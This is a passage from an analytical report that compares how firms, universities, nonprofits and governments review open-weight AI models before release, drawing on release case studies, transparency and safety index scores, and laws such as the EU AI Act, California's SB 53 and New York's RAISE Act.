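| CTRL, 2019 | Salesforce | Exercise to imagine misuse | Partnership on AI | Open at once |
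| OPT-175B, 2022 | Meta | Bias, toxicity, unsafe conversation | None reported | By application |
| YaLM-100B, 2022 | Yandex | None reported | None reported | Open at once |
| BLOOM, 2022 | BigScience | Mainly ethics, data and law | Many institutions took part | Open, some uses forbidden |
| GLM-130B, 2022 | Tsinghua, with a firm | Bias and toxicity | None reported | By application |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2022 | Runway | None reported | None reported | Open, some uses forbidden |
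| LLaMA, 2023 | Meta | Bias, toxicity, false answers | None reported | By application until the leak |
| Alpaca, 2023 | Stanford researchers | Small trial by the developers | Asked Meta for guidance | Withheld at first |
| Vicuna, 2023 | Berkeley-led researchers | None reported for serious harm | None reported | Usable only with LLaMA |

None of these developers seems to have published in advance what would make them stop a release, and only GPT-2 had anything like a worst-case fine-tuning test.

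No type of institution was consistently more careful than the others. In 2019, one firm delayed its largest model for nine months and another released everything at once. The Grover team was far more careful than the Brown group that year. In 2022, the most and least careful releases both came from firms.

The most careful release in each of the three groups of language models arguably came from a firm, if we count OpenAI as one. But this pattern could easily be luck. Leaving out Leahy's unreleased copy, firms made two of the four releases in 2019, two of the four in 2022 and one of the three in 2023. If the type of institution made no difference, the chance of a firm coming first in all three groups would be 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3, or one in twelve. Meta accounts for two of the three results, so they aren't really independent. A reader who values public discussion more than restricted access might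 also rank BLOOM above OPT-175B, and the pattern would disappear.

In all three groups, the most careful developer was also the first to release. OpenAI could not argue in February 2019 that withholding GPT-2 was pointless, because no comparable model was public. The Brown students could make that argument once they had replicated GPT-2, and by September Salesforce and the Grover team could point to models that were already public. The cases therefore can't show whether OpenAI was careful because of the kind of institution it was or because it went first.

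People also remember these cases because something unusual happened, such as a refusal, a leak or a public quarrel. Most university and company releases attracted no such attention. A developer that privately tested a model and decided not to publish it would probably not appear in the table. Leahy's decision is on record only because he had already announced his plan publicly.

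## Do the published statistics show a difference by institutional type?

The matched cases were few and unusual, so figures covering many ordinary releases would be better evidence. The most useful figures come from Reuel and colleagues, who scored 186 release reports and sorted the developers by type. Universities scored slightly higher than firms. But the scores measure how much developers wrote about topics such as bias and energy use, which is a poor measure of how carefully they checked their weights for danger.

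### How the scoring worked

Reuel and colleagues took well-known models from leaderboards and other existing lists. Between July and October 2025, they searched the developers' websites for technical reports, model cards, blog posts and press releases. The 186 models included both open-weight and closed ones, and firms made 53 of the 55 closed models.

Volunteers scored each report on seven topics: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech and violence, unequal performance for different groups or languages, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They gave a topic 0 if the report didn't cover it, 1 for a vague remark, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for a full explanation. When two volunteers scored the same item, their scores matched 85% of the time and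 were within one point 96% of the time.

The table gives the average across all seven topics and for three of them separately. The numbers of developers and models come from adding up the study's list of developers.

| Type | Developers | Models | All seven topics | Sensitive content | Unequal performance | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 5 | 8 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 1.62 | 1.50 |
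| Industry | 40 | 155 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Nonprofits and community collectives | 4 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| Government | 5 | 11 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.27 |

All four types average less than 1, the score for a vague remark on a topic. Half of the reports contained nothing about sensitive content, and two-thirds contained nothing about bias.

### Where the academic lead comes from

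The academic average is based on only eight models, which together earned 43 of a possible 168 points (eight models, seven topics, up to three points per topic). Eight models scoring at the industry average would have earned about 32 points, so the academic lead is about 11 points in total.

More than half of the 43 points came from unequal performance and environmental costs. Academics also wrote more than firms about financial costs, but less about bias, privacy and sensitive content, the last of which is the topic closest to misuse. A developer can report its electricity use accurately without considering what others might do with the model. Without environmental and financial costs, the average across the other five topics is 0.63 for academia, 0.57 for industry and 0.35 for nonprofits.

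The result also depends on how the study classifies BigScience, which supplied three of the eight academic models. BigScience could just as easily go in the category for nonprofits and community collectives. Moving it there would lower the academic average to 0.71 and raise the nonprofit average to 0.62, which would cut the gap between them by more than half.

Some other labels are debatable. The study counts G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, as a government organisation, and does the same with JieyueStar, a Shanghai start-up better known in English as StepFun.

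Stable Diffusion appears under more than one institutional type. The university group in Munich and the firm Runway both published versions of it, and their scores are identical on all seven topics. Runway's documentation probably repeated much of what the university group had written, so the scores reflect a shared document rather than two different approaches to review.

Release dates may also have raised academia's scores. BLOOM and Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, when developers in general wrote more about energy than they did later. The average score for environmental costs was 2.0 for models released in the second quarter of 2022, just before BLOOM, and 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025.

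### How much developers differ within each type

The gap between the academic and industry averages is 0.21. Individual firms differ from each other by much more than that.

| Type | Lowest developer average | Highest developer average |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 0.29 (a joint team from three Chinese institutions) | 1.14 (NeuLab) |
| Industry | 0.00 (nine firms, including xAI and Tencent) | 1.30 (Google) |
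| Nonprofits and community collectives | 0.29 (AI Forever) | 0.61 (EleutherAI) |
| Government | 0.00 (JieyueStar and MCINext) | 0.86 (G42) |

The main text of the study shows only 16 of the 54 developers, and the lowest-scoring firms among them, AI21 Labs and Z.ai, score 0.29. The nine firms that score zero appear only in the appendix. Across all 40 firms, the range of scores is 1.30, about six times the gap between academia and industry.

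A range depends on the two most extreme developers, so a better measure is how much knowing a developer's type helps you guess its average score. If you guessed the overall average, 0.43, for each of the 54 developers, your typical error would be 0.34. (This is the square root of the average squared error, which counts large mistakes more heavily.) If you instead guessed the average for each developer's type, your typical error would be 0.32, which is hardly any improvement.

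Institutional type accounts for about 9% of the variance between developers, or about 3% if developers are weighted by the number of models they released. Because small groups differ by chance, even shuffling the four labels at random among the 54 developers would account for 3/53, or about 6%, of the variance on average, which is only slightly less than the unweighted 9%.

The case for a difference is stronger if we compare only universities with firms. Google, OpenAI and Meta raise the industry average considerably, to 0.56, because they released many models and wrote fairly long reports. If each developer counts once, the industry average falls to 0.39, while the academic average is 0.74. A randomly chosen academic developer would score higher than a randomly chosen firm nearly four times out of five, counting ties as half.

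So, if nothing else is known about them, a university's report will probably be more detailed on these topics than a firm's. This conclusion is tentative because only five of the developers are academic. Knowing a developer's type also usually reveals little, because 40 of the 54 developers are firms, and firms' scores range from 0.00 to 1.30.

How much the same firm reports can also change over time. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for OPT, LLaMA and Llama 2, but described them only vaguely for its latest model in the study. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

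### The regression

Reuel and colleagues also ran a regression, which estimates how one feature of a model is related to its scores while holding other features constant. They compared each other type of institution with industry on each of the seven topics, holding constant the year, the developer's country, whether the weights were open, and whether the developer or an outsider had written the evaluation. These are the results for academia.

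| Topic | Academia compared with industry (log-odds ratio) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.14 | −0.91 to 1.16 |
| Sensitive content | −0.11 | −1.09 to 0.85 |
| Unequal performance | 0.87 | −0.55 to 2.37 |
| Environmental costs | 1.35 | 0.07 to 2.74 |
| Privacy | 0.14 | −1.47 to 1.60 |
| Financial costs | 0.60 | −0.49 to 1.80 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.07 | −1.13 to 1.65 |

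A log-odds ratio of 0 means no difference, and a positive number means that academic models had more detailed reports. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the log-odds ratio converts it into an ordinary odds ratio. For environmental costs, the log-odds ratio was 1.35, so the odds of a higher score were about 3.9 times as high for academic models as for firms' models. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right, runs from 1.07 to about 15 times, so the difference could be very small or very large. The study's main text gives the log-odds ratio as 1.53, but the appendix gives 1.35 in two places, so the digits were probably swapped in the main text.

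Academia clearly differs from industry only on environmental impact, and that result depends on the regression's starting assumption. When Reuel and colleagues reran the regression with a stronger starting assumption that differences are small, the estimate fell to 0.74 and the interval then included zero.

Nonprofits also reported more than firms about environmental costs (estimate 1.45), and this result held under the stronger assumption. They may have reported less about unequal performance, but the interval included zero. Government organisations did not clearly differ from firms in any comparison. Only two of the 21 comparisons with industry showed a clear difference, and both concerned environmental costs.

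The regression also includes evaluations that outsiders published after release. Their evaluations of BLOOM therefore affect the academic estimate, although they are not evidence of what BigScience did before publishing the weights.

Scores depended far more on whether the developer or an outsider wrote the evaluation than on the developer's type. On six of the seven topics, the odds of a higher score were about 9 to 106 times lower for developers' own reports than for outside evaluations. Some of this gap comes from how the researchers collected the evidence. They found outside papers by searching for each topic, so a paper found by searching for bias was likely to cover bias in detail. They also gave a zero to developers that ignored a topic, but did not score outsiders who wrote nothing about it.

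### What these scores leave out

The study covers none of the dangers that make the release of a powerful open-weight model hard to justify. Reuel and colleagues looked at joint evaluations by groups such as the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, but excluded them because they covered subjects outside the study's scope, such as biosecurity. OpenAI therefore got no credit for retraining gpt-oss to see whether it could help with biological attacks, and a developer that measured its carbon emissions but never considered such attacks could get a higher score.

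The scores also don't show who could refuse a release, or whether the developer ran its tests before or after deciding to publish. It is quite possible that universities explain their methods in more detail but do fewer formal checks. Explaining methods is a professional habit for them, and their software habits suggested the same combination. The scores are consistent with universities giving more detailed explanations, but can't test whether they do fewer checks.

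In 2020 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement about its broader impact on society. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected these statements in *AI Ethics Statements* (2022) and recorded what kind of institution the authors worked for. This compares academics with company researchers on more equal terms than Reuel and colleagues' study, because everyone had to answer the same question, whereas the developers in that study chose their own topics. But authors could write the statement after finishing the research, and most of the papers had no dangerous model to release, so differences in what they wrote would be weak evidence of who checks weights more carefully. NeurIPS replaced the requirement with a checklist in 2021.

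### Safeguards designed for open weights

Casper and colleagues checked model documentation for any mention of five safeguards that matter more when anyone can alter a model. On 15 October 2025 they identified the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released a general-purpose text model that year, and they took the most popular model family from each.

| Safeguard | Families that mention it | Which ones |
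|---|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 | Qwen3, Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano, Granite 3.3, Phi-4 |
| Training the model to resist harmful changes | 0 of 10 | None |
| Testing the model after harmful changes | 1 of 10 | gpt-oss |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 | None |
| Ways to trace copies of the model | 0 of 10 | None |

Developers mention training data for six of the model families, but in very different amounts of detail. Alibaba and Google each wrote no more than three sentences, while IBM wrote a whole section for Granite. For some of the six, developers describe only the data used in later stages of training, when the model may already have learned the dangerous material.

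Firms built nine of the ten families. The tenth, LLaDA, is an academic model, and its documentation mentions none of the five safeguards. One model is too few to show that universities are less careful. Only one of the nine firms reported testing a model after harmful changes, so if universities reported such tests at the same rate, a single university model would still lack one eight times out of nine.

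Casper and colleagues separately checked six families of image and video models, most of them common tools for making deepfakes. They found that choosing data for safety was mentioned for only two families, and none of the other safeguards was mentioned for any. They list the early versions of Stable Diffusion under Stability AI, while Reuel and colleagues credit versions to the Munich group and to Runway. The same family of models can therefore count as evidence about firms in one study and universities in another.

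The table describes the situation in October 2025. Since then, Thinking Machines Lab and the Swiss universities behind Apertus have also reported tests of deliberately altered models, bringing the total to at least two firms and one university project. Universities can therefore do such tests, but we don't know how often they do, because nobody has counted the releases that went without one.

A proper comparison of the types would need many more models. If 20% of firms' models and 10% of universities' models went through such a test, a study would need about 200 models of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold. The AI Index's list of notable models for 2025 had only one from academia. Researchers could include less prominent university models, but many of those would be too weak for the test to make sense.

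### Transparency and safety indices

Two well-known indices grade AI developers in more depth, but the latest edition of each covers only companies.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, graded nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, seven experts judged the companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute gave grades from B− to F for the companies' safety frameworks, which are their written rules for when to hold back a model.

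These grades cover all of a company's safety work, including how it monitors models on its own servers, so they are only a rough guide to how it reviews weights. They can also go out of date quickly. Since the previous edition, xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh and Meta had risen from sixth to fourth. The experts considered no evidence from after 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the rules for releasing weights that DeepSeek published later. Axios adds that the reviewers thought the top four companies had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Criteria written beforehand are on the checklist for careful review, but they are much less useful if a company can rewrite them when they become inconvenient.

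The other index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. Several indicators are close to items on the checklist. One covers whether the company has an internal or external body that reviews the model before deployment. Others cover whether it discloses its risk thresholds, the stages of its release and the outsiders who tested the model beforehand. These indicators would be very useful for comparing firms with universities if someone also applied them to universities.

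The published statistics show large differences among firms rather than between institutional types. IBM scored 95 on the index, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Scores also varied widely among companies with open-weight models. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Wan and colleagues think a company's score mostly reflects how much it cares about transparency, rather than pressures that affect the whole industry. Companies that wrote their own submissions also scored considerably higher than those that left the researchers to find the information, so the scores partly reflect how willing each company was to fill in a long form.

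Earlier editions did include projects with links to open-source communities.

| Index | Developers | University or community among them | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, 2023 | 10 | BigScience, jointly with Hugging Face | 37 | 54 |
| Transparency, 2024 | 14 | BigCode, jointly with Hugging Face and ServiceNow | 58 | 85 |
| Transparency, 2025 | 13 | None | 41 | 95 |
| Safety, 2026 | 9 | None | Not given | C+ |

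The averages for different years aren't strictly comparable. In 2024 the researchers began asking developers to submit information, some of which had not been public before, and in 2025 they changed many of the indicators.

BigScience and Hugging Face scored well above the average in 2023. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) gave BigCode and its two corporate partners a joint place in the top three for their code model StarCoder. This is the best result for a community project in any of these statistics, although the index listed the three partners together as a start-up. The result fits the expectation that communities leave unusually good public records.

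BigCode came near the top of a transparency index without reporting any test of StarCoder's ability to write malware, one of the model's most obvious dangers.

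## What predicts careful review better than institutional type?

In the published statistics, firms differed from one another much more than firms as a group differed from universities, so something besides institutional type must affect how developers review their models and report on them. Four likely factors are how capable the model is, what the developer can afford, what it stands to gain or lose, and what the law requires. These overlap a good deal, since a company with more money can build a more capable model, which may then be subject to more laws.

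### Capability

Firms build most of the powerful models, so they would look more careful than universities even if every developer tested its models in proportion to their danger.

Developers often match their tests to the danger. The Apertus team thought tests for biological and nuclear weapons mattered mainly for the most capable models, and DeepSeek's new rules add conditions as a model approaches the best existing models. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the leading closed models, including OpenAI's own GPT-5, which came out two days after gpt-oss.

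But developers of similar models don't always publish similar reviews. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. All three developers are firms, so institutional type can't explain the difference either. DeepSeek and Alibaba may have tested their models privately, so they didn't necessarily review them less carefully than OpenAI did.

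In 2019 the academic team behind Grover also reviewed its model more carefully than Salesforce reviewed the slightly larger CTRL, although a similar model was already public when Salesforce released CTRL.

Capability is also hard to use as a predictor because a developer may not know what its model can do until it has run the tests. A group that assumes its model is harmless will test less, so it is less likely to discover that it was wrong. Capability is a good explanation for why most academic groups never run an expensive weapons test, but it doesn't explain well why firms with similar models behave so differently.

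### Resources

Serious tests can be expensive. In its worst-case study, OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars to spend on computing. More than 100 people worked on Apertus 1.5. An employee of a nonprofit told Reuel and colleagues that it lacked the research staff to evaluate social impacts. Someone at a for-profit start-up guessed that nonprofits evaluate less widely because they have less money.

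If money were the main obstacle to careful review, small developers would do the cheap checks and skip the expensive ones. The table gives a rough judgement of what each checklist item costs.

| Check | Main cost | Within reach of a small developer? |
|---|---|---|
| A body that can refuse release | The model's builders give up the final say | Yes |
| Criteria written beforehand | A few days of thought | Yes |
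| Published record | Staff time | Yes, if short |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Little for multiple-choice questions, a great deal for trials with people | Some of them |
| Worst-case fine-tuning test | Little to remove refusals, much more to add dangerous skills | The simpler version |
| Staged release | Delay and the cost of hosting the model | Sometimes |
| Outside testers | Fees, or help from a public laboratory | Sometimes |

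Developers of every size skip checks that require little effort. Apparently none of the developers in the matched cases from 2019 to 2023 published criteria for stopping a release, although Meta, Salesforce and Yandex had ample resources to write some.

A university group that can train a language model could also run a basic version of the worst-case test. Özcan and colleagues note that removing a model's safeguards takes little expertise or money, so the group could make a copy without them for its own use. Working out how much that copy would help someone in a laboratory is harder, but the group could start with multiple-choice questions.

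Lack of money better explains why developers skip expensive checks than why they skip cheap ones. The small developers that ran expensive checks usually had outside help. EleutherAI ran its retraining experiments with the UK's AI Security Institute, and Swiss government laboratories tested Apertus. Access to outside experts may therefore predict careful review better than a developer's own budget does.

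### Incentives

Concerns about brand, customers and investors can lead a developer to check more carefully or to launch sooner. The most direct evidence of how this works comes from ten interviews by Reuel and colleagues. They spoke to five people from companies, two from nonprofits, two from universities and one from a civil-society organisation.

The company employee who linked evaluations to product adoption, business metrics and regulation also said that sensitive content, such as hate speech, gets "very intensive evaluation", while "we downplay" bias in the current political climate. A university interviewee similarly said that companies fear for their reputation and already list toxic output as a corporate risk, whereas bias is less closely tied to reputation.

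A company has much the same staff, budget and legal form whichever topic it tests, so something else must explain why it examines hate speech closely and neglects bias. Part of the reason is that some topics are harder to measure. Several interviewees complained that good tests don't exist for many topics, and one called designing new ones "incredibly time consuming". But developers used to report their environmental impact in much more detail than they do now, so they evidently know how. Reuel and colleagues attribute that decline to changed incentives.

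The interviews cover social impacts, not weapons or hacking, and the researchers found the interviewees through their own professional contacts. Still, the remark about product adoption suggests a problem for dangerous-capability tests. Few customers choose a chatbot because its developer checked whether it could help make a virus, so developers need another reason to check, such as the law, fear of a scandal or their leaders' convictions.

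Deadlines can also delay evaluations until after launch. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 with little publicity and no accompanying report, and its fairness results appeared a year and a half later. Such a delay matters more when the weights are public.

Universities also have reasons to hurry, such as publishing before a rival group, and some have joined companies in opposing regulation. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) describes an advertising campaign against the bill by a group of technology companies and academic institutions. The group spent roughly $17,000 to $25,000, and the advertisements may have reached more than two million people. The campaign suggests that universities and firms can have similar interests, though opposing a bill doesn't show that an institution reviews its models badly.

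Some behaviour is hard to explain by self-interest alone. OpenAI disclosed that cutting biology data from gpt-oss had no clear effect, and the Apertus team reported that its model gave bad health advice in Serbian. If we explain such candour as good for a developer's reputation, almost any behaviour would count as evidence for incentives. A fairer test would state a prediction in advance, for example that companies selling to banks and hospitals will publish more thorough tests than companies selling to hobbyists.

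### Which laws apply to whom

Legislators could have written separate rules for universities, firms and volunteers. Mostly they have used other criteria.

| Rule | Who it covers | Is there a separate rule for universities? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market, with stricter duties for models that pose systemic risk | No, but models made only for research are exempt |
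| California's SB 53 | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in revenue | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same thresholds, for models with a connection to New York | Yes, it exempts academic research at universities in the state |
| China's ethics review rules | Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies doing ethically sensitive research | No |
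| White House accord | Six companies that signed voluntarily | No university signed |

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts developers of some open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the models. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and basic information about the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

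This exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks, even if it gives the weights away. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues note in *Beyond the Binary* that, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards and documentation beforehand.

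The American state laws start at a higher level. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the California act, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text, so the number of tokens needed to reach a threshold is:

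tokens = threshold ÷ (6 × number of weights)

A model with 70 billion weights, the size of the larger Apertus model, would reach the EU threshold after training on about 24 trillion tokens and the California threshold after about 240 trillion. A well-funded public project could manage the first figure, but the second is ten times larger. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* models, with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion training tokens, used roughly 1/4,400 of the computing that California's definition requires. Such projects fall outside the law because their models are small, and a small company with models that size would too.

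Under the California act, deploying a model includes making it available for copying or modification, so publishing weights counts as deployment. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks and takes them into account when deciding whether to release a model. It must also publish a summary of its assessment of each new frontier model, but it can wait until it uploads the weights. The act doesn't give any official the power to block a release.

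One definition in the act lets a developer assessing catastrophic risk leave out information that the public can already get in a similar form, but only if it is available from a source "other than a foundation model". The developer can cite a textbook or a website, but not a rival's chatbot. This limits a common marginal-risk argument by making it harder for developers to justify each new model by pointing to existing ones, though each company still chooses its own thresholds.

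Frontier developers with less revenue have much lighter duties. They must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk and must publish basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, but they don't have to publish a risk assessment. A new company with rich investors and few sales could train a very powerful model under the lighter rules. Some private universities take in well over $500 million a year, so a university that trained such a model might face the full duties.

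New York's law does refer to institutional type. Section 1426 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that California has no such exemption. Volunteer projects get no exemption in New York. The law defines a "person" to include associations, committees and any group acting together, so a loose collective that trained a frontier model would have to comply.

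So far this difference is theoretical, because the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and hardly any university could afford a model large enough to need the exemption. Distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model at much lower cost, may be a bigger gap. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that an earlier version of the bill covered them but the final one doesn't.

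New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer commits a violation if it breaks its own published framework, so criteria written beforehand will have some legal force. The developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. A draft federal bill from September, described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), would override these state laws. It would also let the government block a model, which none of the state laws allows.

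China's trial measures on science and technology ethics review, in force since December 2023, cover both universities and companies. Institutions doing ethically sensitive AI research must set up a review committee with at least seven members, including a chair. DeepSeek's new ethics committee also has at least seven members and a chair, so the company may have modelled it on these rules. Some projects, including work on algorithms that could mobilise public opinion, also need a second review by outside experts. But the measures are about research projects in general, and a committee could follow them without testing a finished model's weights for dangerous abilities.

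China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that the rules deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The rules don't cover companies and universities that develop a model without offering it as a service to the public in China.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) summarises part of the bargain as "police yourselves".

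Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed in December that each would form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The commitments are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Of the five companies whose reviews of open weights were compared earlier, only OpenAI has signed.

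Apart from New York's exemption, these rules depend on computing power, revenue, risk, the purpose of the work or whether a company has signed up to them. They apply mainly to firms because firms train the largest models.

### Has the law changed how developers review weights?

It is too early to tell how much these laws improve review. The interview evidence suggests that companies respond to regulation, and a legal duty to publish an assessment should at least make it harder to skip one. But OpenAI and the Grover team studied misuse and delayed releasing their largest models in 2019, when no comparable law existed. OpenAI's review of gpt-oss is a less clear example of voluntary care, because OpenAI published the model on 5 August 2025, three days after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

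Laws may also affect whether developers publish weights. AI Frontiers argues that uncertain liability discourages open releases in particular, because a developer cannot control how others use its model. Thresholds also create a "regulatory cliff", where a slightly larger model brings much heavier duties. A company might respond by testing more carefully, but it might also keep the weights private or train a model just below the threshold, neither of which would improve review.

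### When one institution changes

Following one developer over time is a useful test, because its type often stays the same while its behaviour changes. In 2022 and early 2023, for example, Meta switched back and forth between limiting its weights to researchers it approved and releasing them to anyone. It later let the public download newer Llama models under its own licence.

In 2025 Meta released Llama 4, then its most advanced open-weight series. Özcan and colleagues found no public assessment of it against Meta's own safety framework, which didn't commit the company to publishing one. AI Frontiers reported that by August 2025 Meta had delayed its largest Llama model, Behemoth, and suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models behind paywalls. Meta cited "novel safety concerns", although it had once praised open-source AI as a way to "control our own destiny". In 2026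 Meta signed both Microsoft's open letter supporting open weights and the White House accord.

Being a firm alone can't explain these changes. Meta may have become more cautious as its models became more capable, but it also had a commercial reason to stop giving away models that cost so much to build. Keeping weights private also doesn't show that a company reviewed them carefully, because it can withhold a model to sell access to it without ever testing how dangerous a retrained copy would be.

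DeepSeek was also a firm both when it released R1 in January 2025 and when it introduced new release rules in December 2026. In between, its models became more capable, and laws and outside scrutiny increased. Any of these changes could have prompted the new rules, and nobody can yet tell how well DeepSeek will follow them.

Some institutions have changed type. OpenAI became a firm partway through the staged release of GPT-2, with no obvious effect on that project. EleutherAI did its most careful testing after it became a research institute, but by then it also had paid staff and a government partner. The change of type may have mattered mainly because it brought more resources.

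### How type could still matter

A simple causal diagram shows how these factors might fit together:

Institutional type → capability, resources, incentives and legal duties → pre-release review

Investors may give a firm money that nobody would give a university. The firm could then spend it on a larger model that crosses a legal threshold and attracts customers who worry about scandals, which would lead the firm to test more thoroughly. If this is what happens, institutional type affects testing only through money, model size, legal duties and outside pressure, and a university in the same position would test just as carefully.

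An institution's goals can also influence which type it becomes. OpenAI created its for-profit company largely to raise money for bigger models, so its type partly reflects its founders' ambition to build them.

Type would have a direct effect if it still helped to predict careful review among developers alike in capability (K), resources (R), incentives (I) and legal duties (L). With C for a particular check and T for type, as before, P(C | T, K, R, I, L) would then differ from P(C | K, R, I, L). Nobody has enough data to test this. Even if each of the four factors were only rated high or low, the data would have to cover 48 groups of developers, 16 for each of the three types.

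The most plausible direct effect of institutional type is on who can enforce a decision not to release a model. A firm's managers can order employees not to publish it, and employment contracts support the order. Academics usually decide for themselves what to publish, and a head of department who tried to stop them might seem to be attacking academic freedom. In a volunteer collective, a member who disagrees with the decision may already have a copy of the weights and no employer to answer to. A firm might therefore find it easier to hold back a dangerous release than a university or collective with the same model and budget.

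The manager who decides whether to release a model may also be under the most pressure to launch it. Institutions can change who decides without changing type. DeepSeek has given a committee the power to stop its riskier releases. A university could do the same, and the Apertus project already has a safety lead who makes a recommendation before each release.
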